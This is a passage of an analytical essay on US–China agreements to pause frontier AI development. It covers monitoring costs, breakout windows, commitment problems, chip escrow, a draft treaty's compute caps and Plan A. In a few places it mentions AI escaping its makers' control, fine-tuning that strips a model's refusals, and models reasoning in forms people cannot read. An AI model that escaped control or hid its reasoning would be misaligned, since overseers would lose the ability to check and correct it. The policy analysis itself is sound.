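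| The states are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.89 | 6.0 | Never starts |
| The states are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 6.89 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| The leader would get 45% of the control after a race, not 50% | 5.39 | 12.0 | 25.7 |
| The leader would get 55% | 8.94 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| The leader would get 60% | 11.15 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 | 12.0 | 25.5 |

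The cost of monitoring makes the largest difference. At half the cost, the agreement holds until month 31.8. From then on, catching up would take longer than what remains of the 36-month pause, so a breakout could not succeed before the leader restarts on schedule. At twice the cost, the states would not sign the agreement.

A slow response weakens an agreement because the time a state takes to restart its research uses up part of the window. That time includes arguing about the evidence and moving researchers back to their old projects. With a two-month delay, the agreement lasts little more than half as long as with no delay. A state could therefore strengthen an agreement by keeping its research teams ready to resume.

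States that are close in ability have a harder time agreeing. A follower that depends on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with plenty of compute does not, because its own research benefits from every new data centre. If the two states have equally capable AI, a secret advance of any size immediately puts the cheating state ahead. They can reach an agreement only if a small lead does not matter much. Since they need a window of 6.89 months, a lead would have to be at least that long before it became decisive. Cheaper monitoring can make agreement possible in some of these cases. At half the cost, the states need only 3.45 months, so a follower with as much compute as the leader could join an agreement it would otherwise have to refuse.

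A larger lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it can also make the follower less willing to keep the agreement. Gan assumes that if the leader would win most of the control in a race, it also gets most of the control under the agreement. The follower then has less to gain by cooperating and more to gain by breaking out. Gan varies these two effects separately, so the model doesn't show which is larger.

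The states can also make the agreement more valuable by promising to do equally good safety research and letting inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third. The same proportional reduction would lower the 10% risk used in the payoffs to 6.8% and raise the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This small increase adds almost seven months to the agreement, because breaking out becomes less tempting and the states become willing to pay more for monitoring. The promise remains worthwhile as long as checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

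### When a threat to resume development is credible

Monitoring deters a breakout only if the complying state would respond to one. In the main example, that state restarts development once inspectors have found a secret project, because restarting gives it 1.0 and continuing to wait gives it 0.6. Restarting recovers half the control, which is worth 2, but the state survives to enjoy it only 60% of the time, so the expected gain is 1.2. Against this, it spends an extra 0.6 on development. Its risk of not surviving also rises by 20 percentage points, and since survival is worth 1, this takes away another 0.2, leaving a net gain of 0.4.

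With the other inputs unchanged, waiting becomes the better choice for the leader once a race carries more than a 53% risk of catastrophe. The follower can then break out openly, because it knows the leader would rather fall behind than join a race that would probably kill everyone.

Gan takes the pace and danger of AI development from a scenario in this range, which gives a single country developing AI at full speed a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the simulation, a race between two countries from the start of the pause raises the chance to 80%, while a pause that both keep for 36 months lowers it to 2.3%. At 80%, the control a state would recover by restarting is worth only 0.4, less than the extra 0.6 in development costs. No amount of monitoring could deter a breakout at this stage, because nobody would act on the inspectors' findings.

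Safety research during the pause makes a later race less deadly, which slowly restores the threat of racing. After 6.1 months, the leader would again rather race than wait. By month 10.4, the window has become too short for affordable monitoring. Monitoring can therefore sustain the agreement for only about four months, from month 6.1 to month 10.4. States in this position would need some other reason to comply during the first six months.

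A milder danger does not help either. If development at full speed carries a 25% risk, a race carries 28%. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but the states gain much less by avoiding a race, and the agreement fails at month 0.1. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until month 5.3. In the main example, where the agreement lasts 18.9 months, the danger is intermediate and a race carries a 40% risk. This kind of agreement works best when governments think racing is dangerous enough to avoid but would still be willing to resume it.

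A threat to resume development is fairly credible, since the complying state would be acting in its own interest. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* discusses a much harsher threat, in which each side destroys the other's data centres after a violation. The research group doubts that a government would carry it out, because it would expect to lose its own data centres too and could avoid this by joining the race instead. Some of Forethought's doubts also apply to the threat to resume development. A new president may care less about the pause than the one who signed it, and if AI could advance dramatically within a week, a government that took several days to decide might respond too late.

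### Which conclusions survive other inputs

Gan has no evidence for how much a government values survival and control, and treats both values as illustrations, but the results depend heavily on them. If control is worth 6 instead of 4, the same formulas give a critical window of 8.63 months, and the agreement ends just before month 12. If control is worth 2, a state gains no more from breaking out than from cooperating, so there is nothing to deter. The same is true if control is still worth 4 but the state puts the risk of a catastrophe after its own breakout at 34% or more. A government with those beliefs is in something closer to a trust dilemma and mainly needs reassurance. The model can therefore be used to work out what would stop states that want to cheat, but not whether they want to.

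Even with adequate monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as in a trust dilemma. Good monitoring makes it possible for both states to keep the agreement, but each must still convince the other that it will.

The model is weakest in explaining why a breakout by the follower would be decisive. Gan counts the leader's position as lost as soon as the follower overtakes it. But suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen systems, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. At month 39.6, the leader becomes the first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could turn it into a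 military advantage before the leader recovered.

This makes a breakout by the leader look like the more serious threat, but the model is less informative about it because Gan assumes a 12-month window throughout the pause rather than deriving one. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is enough for a decisive lead, the agreement ends at month 12.4. If the leader has to complete all 18 months of development to win, the agreement still ends at month 18.9.

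The benefits of a pause also depend on whether the danger ends when one country reaches the final milestone. In most of the simulations it does, because that country somehow removes the danger from the other country's AI as well. A 24-month mutual pause then leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the follower instead goes on developing dangerous systems, the chance is 79%. States that expected this would see less reason to accept a pause, unless they had also agreed on what to do afterwards.

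Some of Gan's other simplifications make agreement look easier than it would be. In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, both states always accept their findings, and inspections use resources but reveal no military secrets. Gan also ignores that a catastrophe could happen during the pause and that governments care less about distant losses, both of which would increase the monitoring needed. On the other hand, the model covers only one decision at a time, and states that expect to renew an agreement repeatedly have more to lose by cheating.

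The figures for the pace and danger of development come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also wrote Plan A. It gives the 18 months of development and the 75% risk only as examples and calls both highly uncertain. Its estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up are also rough judgments. The length of development hardly affects when the agreement ends. When Gan doubles it to 36 months, the agreement lasts until month 19.1 instead of 18.9. But a pause of the same length then removes less of the danger, leaving a 10.3% chance of catastrophe instead of 2.3%.

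The growth rate of compute matters more. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement ends at month 10.9. In Gan's main example, compute quadruples every year, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so the window may shrink a little more slowly than in the example. However, extra compute may speed up research more than Gan assumes. In the model, ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast, whereas Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that it would make rapid AI-driven progress about five times as fast.

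In every version that has a window, the window is shorter after 24 months than at the start, and it is usually shorter when the rivals are more alike. These conclusions are much firmer than any of the dates, but they depend on compute continuing to grow. If the states also stopped adding compute, the follower's catch-up time would remain at 12 months and the agreement would not run out for this reason. Forethought leans towards a ban on new data centres and chip factories at first, with slow progress through better software. It sees two drawbacks. The main one is that extra compute is probably a safer way to make AI more capable than new software. The other is that secret projects can obtain new software more easily than chips.

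The six-month lag is reasonable as a historical average. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. But the gap on general tests is now smaller than that, and China may depend less on copying than the follower in the model does. The follower's own research is only as productive as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute, which is about a sixtyfold gap. The real gap is probably smaller, though still large. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

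Gan gives a formula for a follower that doesn't copy at all. If it breaks out in month d of the pause, it catches up in

(1/γ) ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL))e^(−γd)/κ] months.

L is the follower's lag in months, κ is its research capacity as a fraction of the leader's, and γ is ln 2/12, the monthly growth of that capacity. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has a κ of about 0.32. It would take 11.3 months to close a gap that was six months when the pause began, but only 7.1 months to close a three-month gap. With Gan's payoffs and monitoring cost, an agreement with a follower three months behind would last about two weeks. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last about 14 months. Copying would shorten both periods. With a gap as small as the present one, whether a pause could last may therefore depend mainly on what it costs the two states to inspect each other.

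## Why a state that has fallen far behind may not obtain safe terms

When two states are close, each can offer to slow down if the other does. A state that has fallen far behind cannot bargain this way, because its rival has little to fear from its progress. It may be a dominated party, meaning that its rival can get what it wants whatever the state does. Once the rival can deploy a very powerful AI system without the dominated party's consent, that party may be unable to secure thorough testing of the system, limits on its use, or a share of control over it.

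The rival might still test its system carefully for its own sake or share the benefits out of generosity, but the weaker state could not make it do either. China is second but probably not dominated now, because it trails the United States by only two to seven months on published tests and has nuclear weapons. It could become dominated if the American lead grew quickly. Most other states are much closer to being dominated, and their terms depend largely on what the main parties will offer them to join.

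A state can lack influence because it has little to offer the leading state or threaten it with, because nobody can hold the leader to its promises later, or because it cannot check what the leader has built. These problems need different remedies. Better inspections, for example, do not help a state that the leader has no reason to bargain with.

### Having little to offer or threaten

Suppose a leader and a follower would each lose 10 in a catastrophe. The leader could cut the risk of one by 8 percentage points by running extra tests on its system, but it would lose 1 by doing so. The tests are worth only 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 to the leader, so it declines to run them. They are also worth 0.8 to the follower, so the two states together would gain 1.6 and lose 1. The follower would offer as much as 0.8 in return for the tests, and the leader would accept anything above 0.2. But if the follower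 has nothing that the leader values at more than 0.2, the leader won't run the tests, even if both states fully understand the danger.

A follower would most naturally offer to limit its own AI development in exchange for safe terms. A leader would value that offer highly if the follower were two months behind, but very little if it were five years behind. A distant follower would need to offer something else, such as money, access to its market or useful safety research.

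A threat could also persuade the leader. If the follower could credibly create a 5% chance of a disruption that would leave the leader 4 worse off, the leader's expected loss would be 0.2, which is just enough to persuade it. However, the leader has to believe that the follower would carry out the threat. The tests are worth only 0.8 to the follower, so the leader can probably ignore any threat if the follower would lose more than 0.8 by carrying it out.

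Testing is the easiest of the three terms to obtain, because the leader shares the benefit. If the tests cut the risk by more than 10 points, the leader would run them without being asked. Limits on use and a share of control are harder to obtain, because the leader loses roughly what the follower gains. A follower that wants a tenth of the control has to offer something worth nearly as much in return, and a state that is far behind is unlikely to have that much to offer. Gan's model of a pause also suggests that unequal prospects make agreement harder, because the pause ends sooner if the leader expects to get more than half the control after a race.

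### Promises that the leader will later want to break

The follower might accept a promise of good treatment later, but the leader may be unable to make a credible one. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that under very broad conditions rational states have some settlement that both would prefer to a costly war. One reason they may fight anyway is a commitment problem, in which one side will later have reason to break the settlement and nobody can force it to comply.

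Suppose two states, a leader and a follower in AI, are dividing something worth 1 in each of four periods, such as influence over how the world uses AI. The follower could act now, for instance by attacking the leader's data centres. It would win everything with probability 0.5, and the conflict would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Conflict is therefore worth 4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.9 to each state. An equal split would give each of them 2, so both would prefer it.

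After the first period, however, the leader's new AI reduces the follower's chance of winning to 0.1. Acting then would be worth only 3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the leader can offer 0.2 for the remaining three periods and the follower will accept. Even if the leader gives up everything in the first period, waiting brings the follower only 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The follower therefore acts now, although both states know an equal split would have been better.

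This calculation follows Fearon in assuming that the leader dictates the later terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead works out the most generous promise a stronger state could be expected to keep. In the example, the leader could get 3 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 2.6 by fighting later, so it would not accept less than 2.6 of the remaining 3. That leaves the follower at most 0.4 later, so waiting is worth at most 1.4, still less than 1.9.

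Neither state in this example is mistaken about the other, and the leader need not be especially aggressive. As Fearon puts it, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", rather than because it expects an attack. Reassurances about the leader's intentions therefore do not solve the problem. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have had strong reasons to break that promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but he does not think it caused the war by itself.

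Powell's general result is that a deal fails when power shifts by more than the states would save by avoiding conflict. Here the leader's value from fighting rises by 0.7, from 1.9 to 2.6, while the conflict would waste only 0.2. If the follower's chance of winning fell to 0.1 in smaller steps, the states could avoid a conflict:

| Period | Follower's chance of winning | Value to it of acting | What the leader pays it to wait |
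|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The follower receives 1.9 in total, as much as it could get by acting in the first period, and the leader keeps 2.1. The follower still ends up just as weak as before, but the leader compensates it as its power declines, so it does not have to trust a distant promise. An agreement that slows the leader down may therefore prevent a conflict even if it does not narrow the final gap. Faster AI progress makes a deal harder for the same reason.

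A follower should also be careful about giving up the source of its bargaining power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, partly because they did not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A state that closes its AI laboratories in return for a later share of the benefits takes a similar risk. Powell shows that such concessions are most dangerous when a single concession greatly changes the balance of power. The follower would be safer giving up its capacity in small stages, each in exchange for something it receives immediately.

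A follower that expects bad terms later may also rush its own AI into use, like the players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A voluntary pause does not help, since it leaves the players' payoffs unchanged. A state that is very far behind has no comparable system to rush out, so it is more likely to put inadequately tested AI in charge of weapons or cyber operations to try to make up for its weakness.

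### Being unable to check the leader's system

Suppose the follower in the testing example does have something to offer and promises the leader 0.5 for running the tests. If the leader skips them, it saves 1 and loses 0.8 in safety, for a gain of 0.2. If the follower finds out, it withholds the 0.5, so it needs at least a 40% chance of finding out to deter the leader from skipping the tests. If it offers 0.8, a 25% chance is enough, but if it offers only 0.2, it has to be certain of catching the leader. A follower that is bad at checking must offer more for the same tests, and if its chance of noticing is below 25%, it would have to offer more than it is willing to give.

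A state that is far behind in AI is likely to be bad at checking a rival's AI systems, because it has fewer experts and weaker AI tools. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay about AI systems that bargain with each other, suggests that one party is least likely to understand another's reasoning when their abilities are very unequal. Even a far more capable examiner can fail, as biologists still understand little of how the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* produce its behaviour. The comparison with states is loose, since an inspector can confirm that a test took place without understanding how the system thinks. But the inspector also has to judge whether the test was any good, which is much harder when the system is more capable than any the inspector's own state has.

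*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes what a rival of the United States would have to verify before it could rely on limits built into American AI. The rival would need to know that the systems it had heard about could not, or would not, help to attack it. It would also need to know that the United States had no other highly capable systems, which might mean tracking large amounts of compute across the country. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train the model to stop refusing requests, so the rival would have to keep checking that the model in use was the one it had examined.

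A follower that lacks the expertise to do the checking itself could ask a technically stronger country, trusted by both sides, to do it. However, the leader would still have to let the inspectors in.

### Acquiescing, agreeing beforehand or coercing

A state that expects its rival to deploy very powerful AI within a couple of years can accept this, try to agree on terms beforehand, or try to stop the rival by force or pressure.

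A state can avoid conflict by acquiescing, and great powers have sometimes done so. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to preserve its nuclear monopoly, and Britain gave up its leading position to the United States without a war. But a state that acquiesces also accepts whatever safety precautions its rival considers worthwhile, and whatever the rival later does with its AI system.

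Coercion could start with sanctions and escalate to sabotage and air strikes. Iran's nuclear programme has faced all three. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of its centrifuges, and the United States bombed its facilities in 2025. Sanctions and sabotage usually delay a determined state without stopping it, so the attacker must then escalate or give up. These methods would be even less reliable against a rival that is richer than Iran and has nuclear weapons.

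An agreement before deployment would need at least to forbid deployment until the system had passed agreed safety tests, and to settle what the rival may use the system for. Medical research should be fairly uncontroversial, but research in fundamental physics could lead to new weapons as well as new sources of energy. States have strong views about such uses, so an agreement that covered only safety tests would leave a major source of conflict.

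A prior agreement is probably the least bad of these responses. It gives the weaker state some say over the outcome without starting a confrontation that could turn into a nuclear war. Its weakness is the commitment problem, which nobody has yet shown how to solve. It also involves some coercion, because one of the leader's reasons to sign is that the weaker state might otherwise interfere.

### How strong the leader's position would really be

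The follower might not need to bargain for safety if the leader fears, as Rendall and colleagues do, that it could lose control of its own system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a fear would make a leader hold back. In its model, two states either pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The value of a safe victory is set at 1, and the harm from a catastrophe can be greater. Both states pause if that harm is great enough, and both race if it is small. In other cases, the leader pauses because it would probably win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe, while the follower races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning.

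In those cases the leader wants the follower to be careful, which gives a follower that could still build a dangerous system some bargaining power and an unfortunate incentive to look reckless. The leader's concern does not help a state that is too far behind to be dangerous. Fear of an accident also gives the leader no reason to limit how it uses a system that works. The follower's bargaining power depends on the leader believing in the danger. Roussel and colleagues think there is currently limited room for a moratorium, though they expect it to grow as governments take the risk more seriously.

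Nuclear weapons are a stronger objection to the dominated-party argument. In a chapter of RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that a well-prepared nuclear state would be very hard to disarm. An attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the operation. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because the other state could smuggle in a bomb or send one by underwater drone. Fearon points out that American superiority has not forced North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, to give up its nuclear weapons or change its other policies.

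Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. This makes it hard for a leader to invade or overthrow a nuclear-armed follower, and I don't expect better AI alone to change that. But the follower's threat of nuclear war is much less credible when it wants a longer testing period or a share of the profits. Nuclear weapons also cannot deter an AI system that has escaped its makers' control.

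The high cost of nuclear war makes a preventive attack less tempting, but it also weakens the follower's threat to launch one. Let Δ be the amount by which the leader's chance of winning will rise and d the fraction of everything at stake that a war would destroy. In Powell's model, states that care about the future enough fight if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the follower attacks only if the leader's chance of winning rises by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough, so the follower keeps the peace but may have to accept poor terms. A government that underestimates the damage may still attack.

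Leads may also be temporary, since a follower can copy or steal much of the leader's work. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, suggests that China might be content to let the United States go first and then exploit its discoveries. A follower that expects to catch up soon has less reason to accept a bad deal or risk a war.

However, a temporary lead can itself give the leader a reason to attack if the leader can use it decisively. Suppose that the follower's chance of winning in the four-period example falls to 0.1 in the second period, but returns to 0.5 in the third because the follower has copied the leader's AI. The leader is now the state whose power is about to decline. Attacking in the second period is worth 2.6 to the leader, which is more than the 2.1 it can get at most by waiting. That 2.1 consists of 1 in the second period and 1.1 afterwards, because the follower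 could secure 0.9 of the final 2 by fighting. Copying therefore makes the follower safer only if the leader cannot do much damage before the follower catches up.

The weaker state may also control something the leader needs, such as chips, chipmaking machines or rare earths, most of which China refines. In the testing example, the leader would agree to the tests in exchange for supplies worth more than 0.2 to it. This leverage works best while the leader is still building data centres, because an embargo can delay the next data centre but cannot switch off a model the leader has already trained. The leader can also stockpile supplies or find other suppliers if it sees an embargo coming.

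### What a leading United States could promise

Patell and Guest ask how the United States, while it still has reason to worry about its rivals' response, could reassure them that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two main difficulties. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Even if the present government is sincere, a later one may have different aims, or the same officials may change their minds when domination becomes possible.

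In their analysis, the United States could not prove its good intentions simply by spending a large sum. An aggressive government in its position would spend it too, because avoiding an attack now would give it the chance to dominate everyone later. The loss has to depend on whether the government keeps its promise. In the four-period example, the follower needs at least 0.9 after the first period to make waiting worthwhile, but the leader would later prefer to give it 0.2. The leader could make its promise credible by putting up at least 0.7 that it would lose if it broke the promise. It would benefit from doing this, because the deal gives it 2.1 and a conflict gives it 1.9.

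Concern for its reputation is unlikely to be enough to make the country keep its promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that dominated the world would need other countries' goodwill less. Patell and Guest therefore consider several further assurances, some of which depend on technology that does not yet exist.

| Assurance | How it would work | Main weakness | What the follower must check |
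|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty in a model's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave | The model refuses to help attack another country | Users can often get around refusals, and the owner can retrain the model | The model has not changed, and the leader has no others |
| Limits built into chips | The hardware prevents certain dangerous capabilities | The technology may take several years, and general research can still produce weapons | Nobody has altered the chips or built others without limits |
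| More control by Congress over first strikes and covert action | A president who breaks the promise pays a higher political price | Presidents may find exceptions | Officials follow the rules, even in secret programmes |
| Chips in escrow | A third country holds American chips and can seize or destroy them | The amount may be too small, or the leader may take the chips back | The chips are a large enough part of the leader's compute |
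| Active shields | Weapons work only after an enemy attacks | Either side may deceive the sensors | The leader has no large arsenal without these limits |
| Automatic degradation | A first strike disables some of the leader's own weapons or data centres | A false alarm could trigger it, and the leader could build replacements | The trigger works and covers new systems |

The political measures are the easiest to begin, but a rival has reason to discount them. American law requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. During the 2011 air strikes on Libya, the government argued that the operation did not count as hostilities. One past bill on war powers covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a short attack by automated weapons.

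Escrow seems more promising because it gives the follower a material guarantee. The United States could place many chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely for ordinary work. It would not need a date for their return, so it could not wait for that date and then break its promise. To keep the chips after an attack, it would have to defeat both its rival and the country that held them. The chips would also become more valuable as AI became more useful, which partly answers the concern that today's penalties will look small later, though not if AI made new chips cheap and plentiful. Patell and Guest also think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement under present conditions.

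Some narrower assurances may be easier to provide. For example, a missile could be built to disable itself over a rival's territory. It would only have to determine its location, whereas a weapon that works only after an enemy attacks has to detect an attack, and each side would have an incentive to fool it. The missile's restriction would not protect the rival from every kind of attack, but the two states could probably agree on it more easily and test it more thoroughly.

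No single measure has to reassure the follower completely. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the follower's independence. The chance of the outcome it fears is then 12.5%. If assurances reduce the last of the three figures to 20%, the total falls to 5%, which might be low enough to make a preventive war clearly not worth the risk. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to prove to a rival that is certain of American dominance and hostility, but considerably easier if the rival has realistic doubts. A public promise could still backfire by convincing the rival that new AI weapons are on the way.

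### When the terms have to be settled

The follower needs to secure binding terms before the leader can deploy advanced AI without its consent. Until then, the follower can still bargain by offering its own restraint, delaying the leader or threatening to compete. The leader also has more reason to accept limits while it is unsure of winning, since the same limits would protect it if it lost. Once the leader is far ahead, the follower has much less bargaining power and the leader has much less reason to want that protection.

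*Towards mutually assured cooperation* warns that people will probably recognise the point at which AI becomes decisive only in hindsight. An agreement that takes effect when one state has a decisive system could therefore come too late. An earlier and more visible trigger, such as the start of a very large training run, would be safer. But the states may not want to agree until they take the danger seriously, so the period in which a deal is both possible and useful could be short.

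*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing possible agreements by how much the first state to break one would improve its chance of winning the race. In the four-period example, the follower can reasonably wait if its chance of winning stays at one third or higher after the first period. An agreement could keep its chance at that level or higher by slowing the leader, or by letting the follower keep enough chips and researchers to resume its own work.

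The states could wait to agree on a detailed list of permitted uses until they know more about what the system can do. But the chips in escrow, the inspectors' access and the follower's right to object to deployment should be in place before the leader can act alone, because they would give the leader a reason to keep negotiating about the rest.

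## Choosing what the agreement limits and when it ends

States can limit how much compute goes into training a model, what research people do, when a company may release a system, or what a government may use it for. Broad limits are harder to get around, but they require each state to give up more. The states also have to decide when the limits will loosen, because few governments would give up the benefits of better AI forever.

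### A ban on large training runs

The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It follows earlier proposals such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone will learn to control superintelligence before somebody builds it, so they would halt progress towards it for as long as that takes, possibly for decades. Their main limits apply to training:

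| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

The ceiling is low enough that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as many operations as the ceiling. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting compute, with a wide margin for error. For a run that needs approval, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and training data and use only techniques from an agreed list. Some safe projects, such as medical systems or self-driving cars, could get exemptions.

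Developers could evade these limits by training on hidden chips, so each state has 120 days to put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored data centre. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move it and use it remotely. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so one private cluster of that size could not practically exceed the ceiling. But a hundred such clusters working together at full speed could exceed it in about a week, which is one reason to ban research on training a model across scattered sites.

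The research ban also covers better chips and better methods for training general-purpose AI, but not work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, holding capability constant for four years would require lowering the ceiling from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could perform in nine days. Without a research ban, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. By the same estimate, the draft's numbers are already out of date. Algorithms would have improved about 4.3-fold between August 2025 and December 2026, so negotiators would now need a ceiling of about 2.3 × 10²³ to keep the same margin.

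The draft lets companies keep running their existing models, so people would keep today's chatbots and coding tools. In 2025 this seemed fairly safe, because those models could do little to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could automate much of that research, an agreement would have to control how people run them as well as how they train them. METR has tentatively found that help from AI explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests that this point is close or has already passed. A 2026 version of the draft would probably have to stop companies from using their best models for AI research, and such use is much harder to check than training.

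### Shared progress under Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) recommends letting AI advance in the United States and China together, at a controlled pace. It presents this recommendation as a story in which action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, summarises the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

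The two governments first declare their compute and move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can monitor. They then stop all new training while people keep using existing models. The pause lasts about six months in 2029, according to the project's *AI 2040 transparency plan*. From the early 2030s, existing companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek train new models under a shared capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. Around 2035, the countries stop raising the ceiling at AI that matches the best human experts. For about five years after that, they use these systems, confined to secure data centres, to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

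They restart in about 2040, but *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the plan lets the halt continue indefinitely if they have not solved the problem by then. Once the governments are confident that their AI is safe, they give it final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people still make ordinary policy. Most governments would probably find giving up that control harder to accept than the halt.

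Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons against simply stopping in 2029 and waiting. Arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually. The project expects that each state could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and calculates that a secret program using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until someone could train dangerous AI on university hardware. The plan is therefore to finish the safety work while the agreement still holds. Gan's results suggest that even this may be too slow, because affordable monitoring stops working after 19 months in Gan's main example.

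Open research keeps companies and countries level. Under this arrangement, developers publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments but keep the model weights secret. A company that found a better training method would have to share it at once, so companies would have less reason to race for one. Today, a developer might let its models reason in a form that people cannot read, if this made them more capable, for fear that a rival would do so first. Under open research, the developer could see that no rival was trying this, and it would gain no lasting advantage by trying it itself.

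Equal algorithms would not keep two countries even if one economy grew much faster than the other. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year, respectively, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. The plan therefore restricts AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

Publishing algorithms also helps anyone with hidden chips. The project roughly guesses that about 67% of new algorithms would leak under open research, about 47% if researchers worked inside secure sites and published only edited reports, and 14% if they could not leave those sites. It still prefers openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and outside experts can correct regulators only if they can see the research.

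One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would make it a crime to spread advanced AI research, arguing that most progress comes from researchers sharing what they find. Another commenter replied that the two governments would still learn of any breakthrough, and each could then use it in secret. Someone else suggested restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve slowly, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. Gan's model gives this idea some support, because in the model the response window stops shrinking if the states stop adding compute.

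### Who decides what is safe

Plan A describes in detail how each government would see what the other is doing, but has very little about how they would settle disagreements over it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, cites an example from the plan's story, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. More generally, the parties ban whatever most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

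The critic objects that states sign agreements partly to avoid settling every dispute by a contest of strength. Each state would also be giving its rival the ability to cripple its data centres, so it would want to know beforehand what might lead the rival to use it. One of the plan's authors replies that the team debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. The author also argues that open research and the ability to retaliate would greatly improve on the present, even if governments had to work out how to handle each case as it arose.

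The reply is reasonable if the alternative is no agreement, but it doesn't answer the objection. A government can't judge whether an agreement is worth signing if it doesn't know what the ceiling will be or what happens when the parties disagree about raising it. A simple remedy would be to keep the ceiling fixed unless both states agree to raise it. Scher and colleagues use a rule like this for their limits, except that the head of the technical body can make urgent changes for thirty days. Either state could block an increase for bad reasons, but each would at least know the worst that the other could do under the rule.

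The critic also fears that governments would read what people ask AI systems, because Plan A reserves only about 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power worldwide for fully private use. The author answered that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

### A short pause to negotiate

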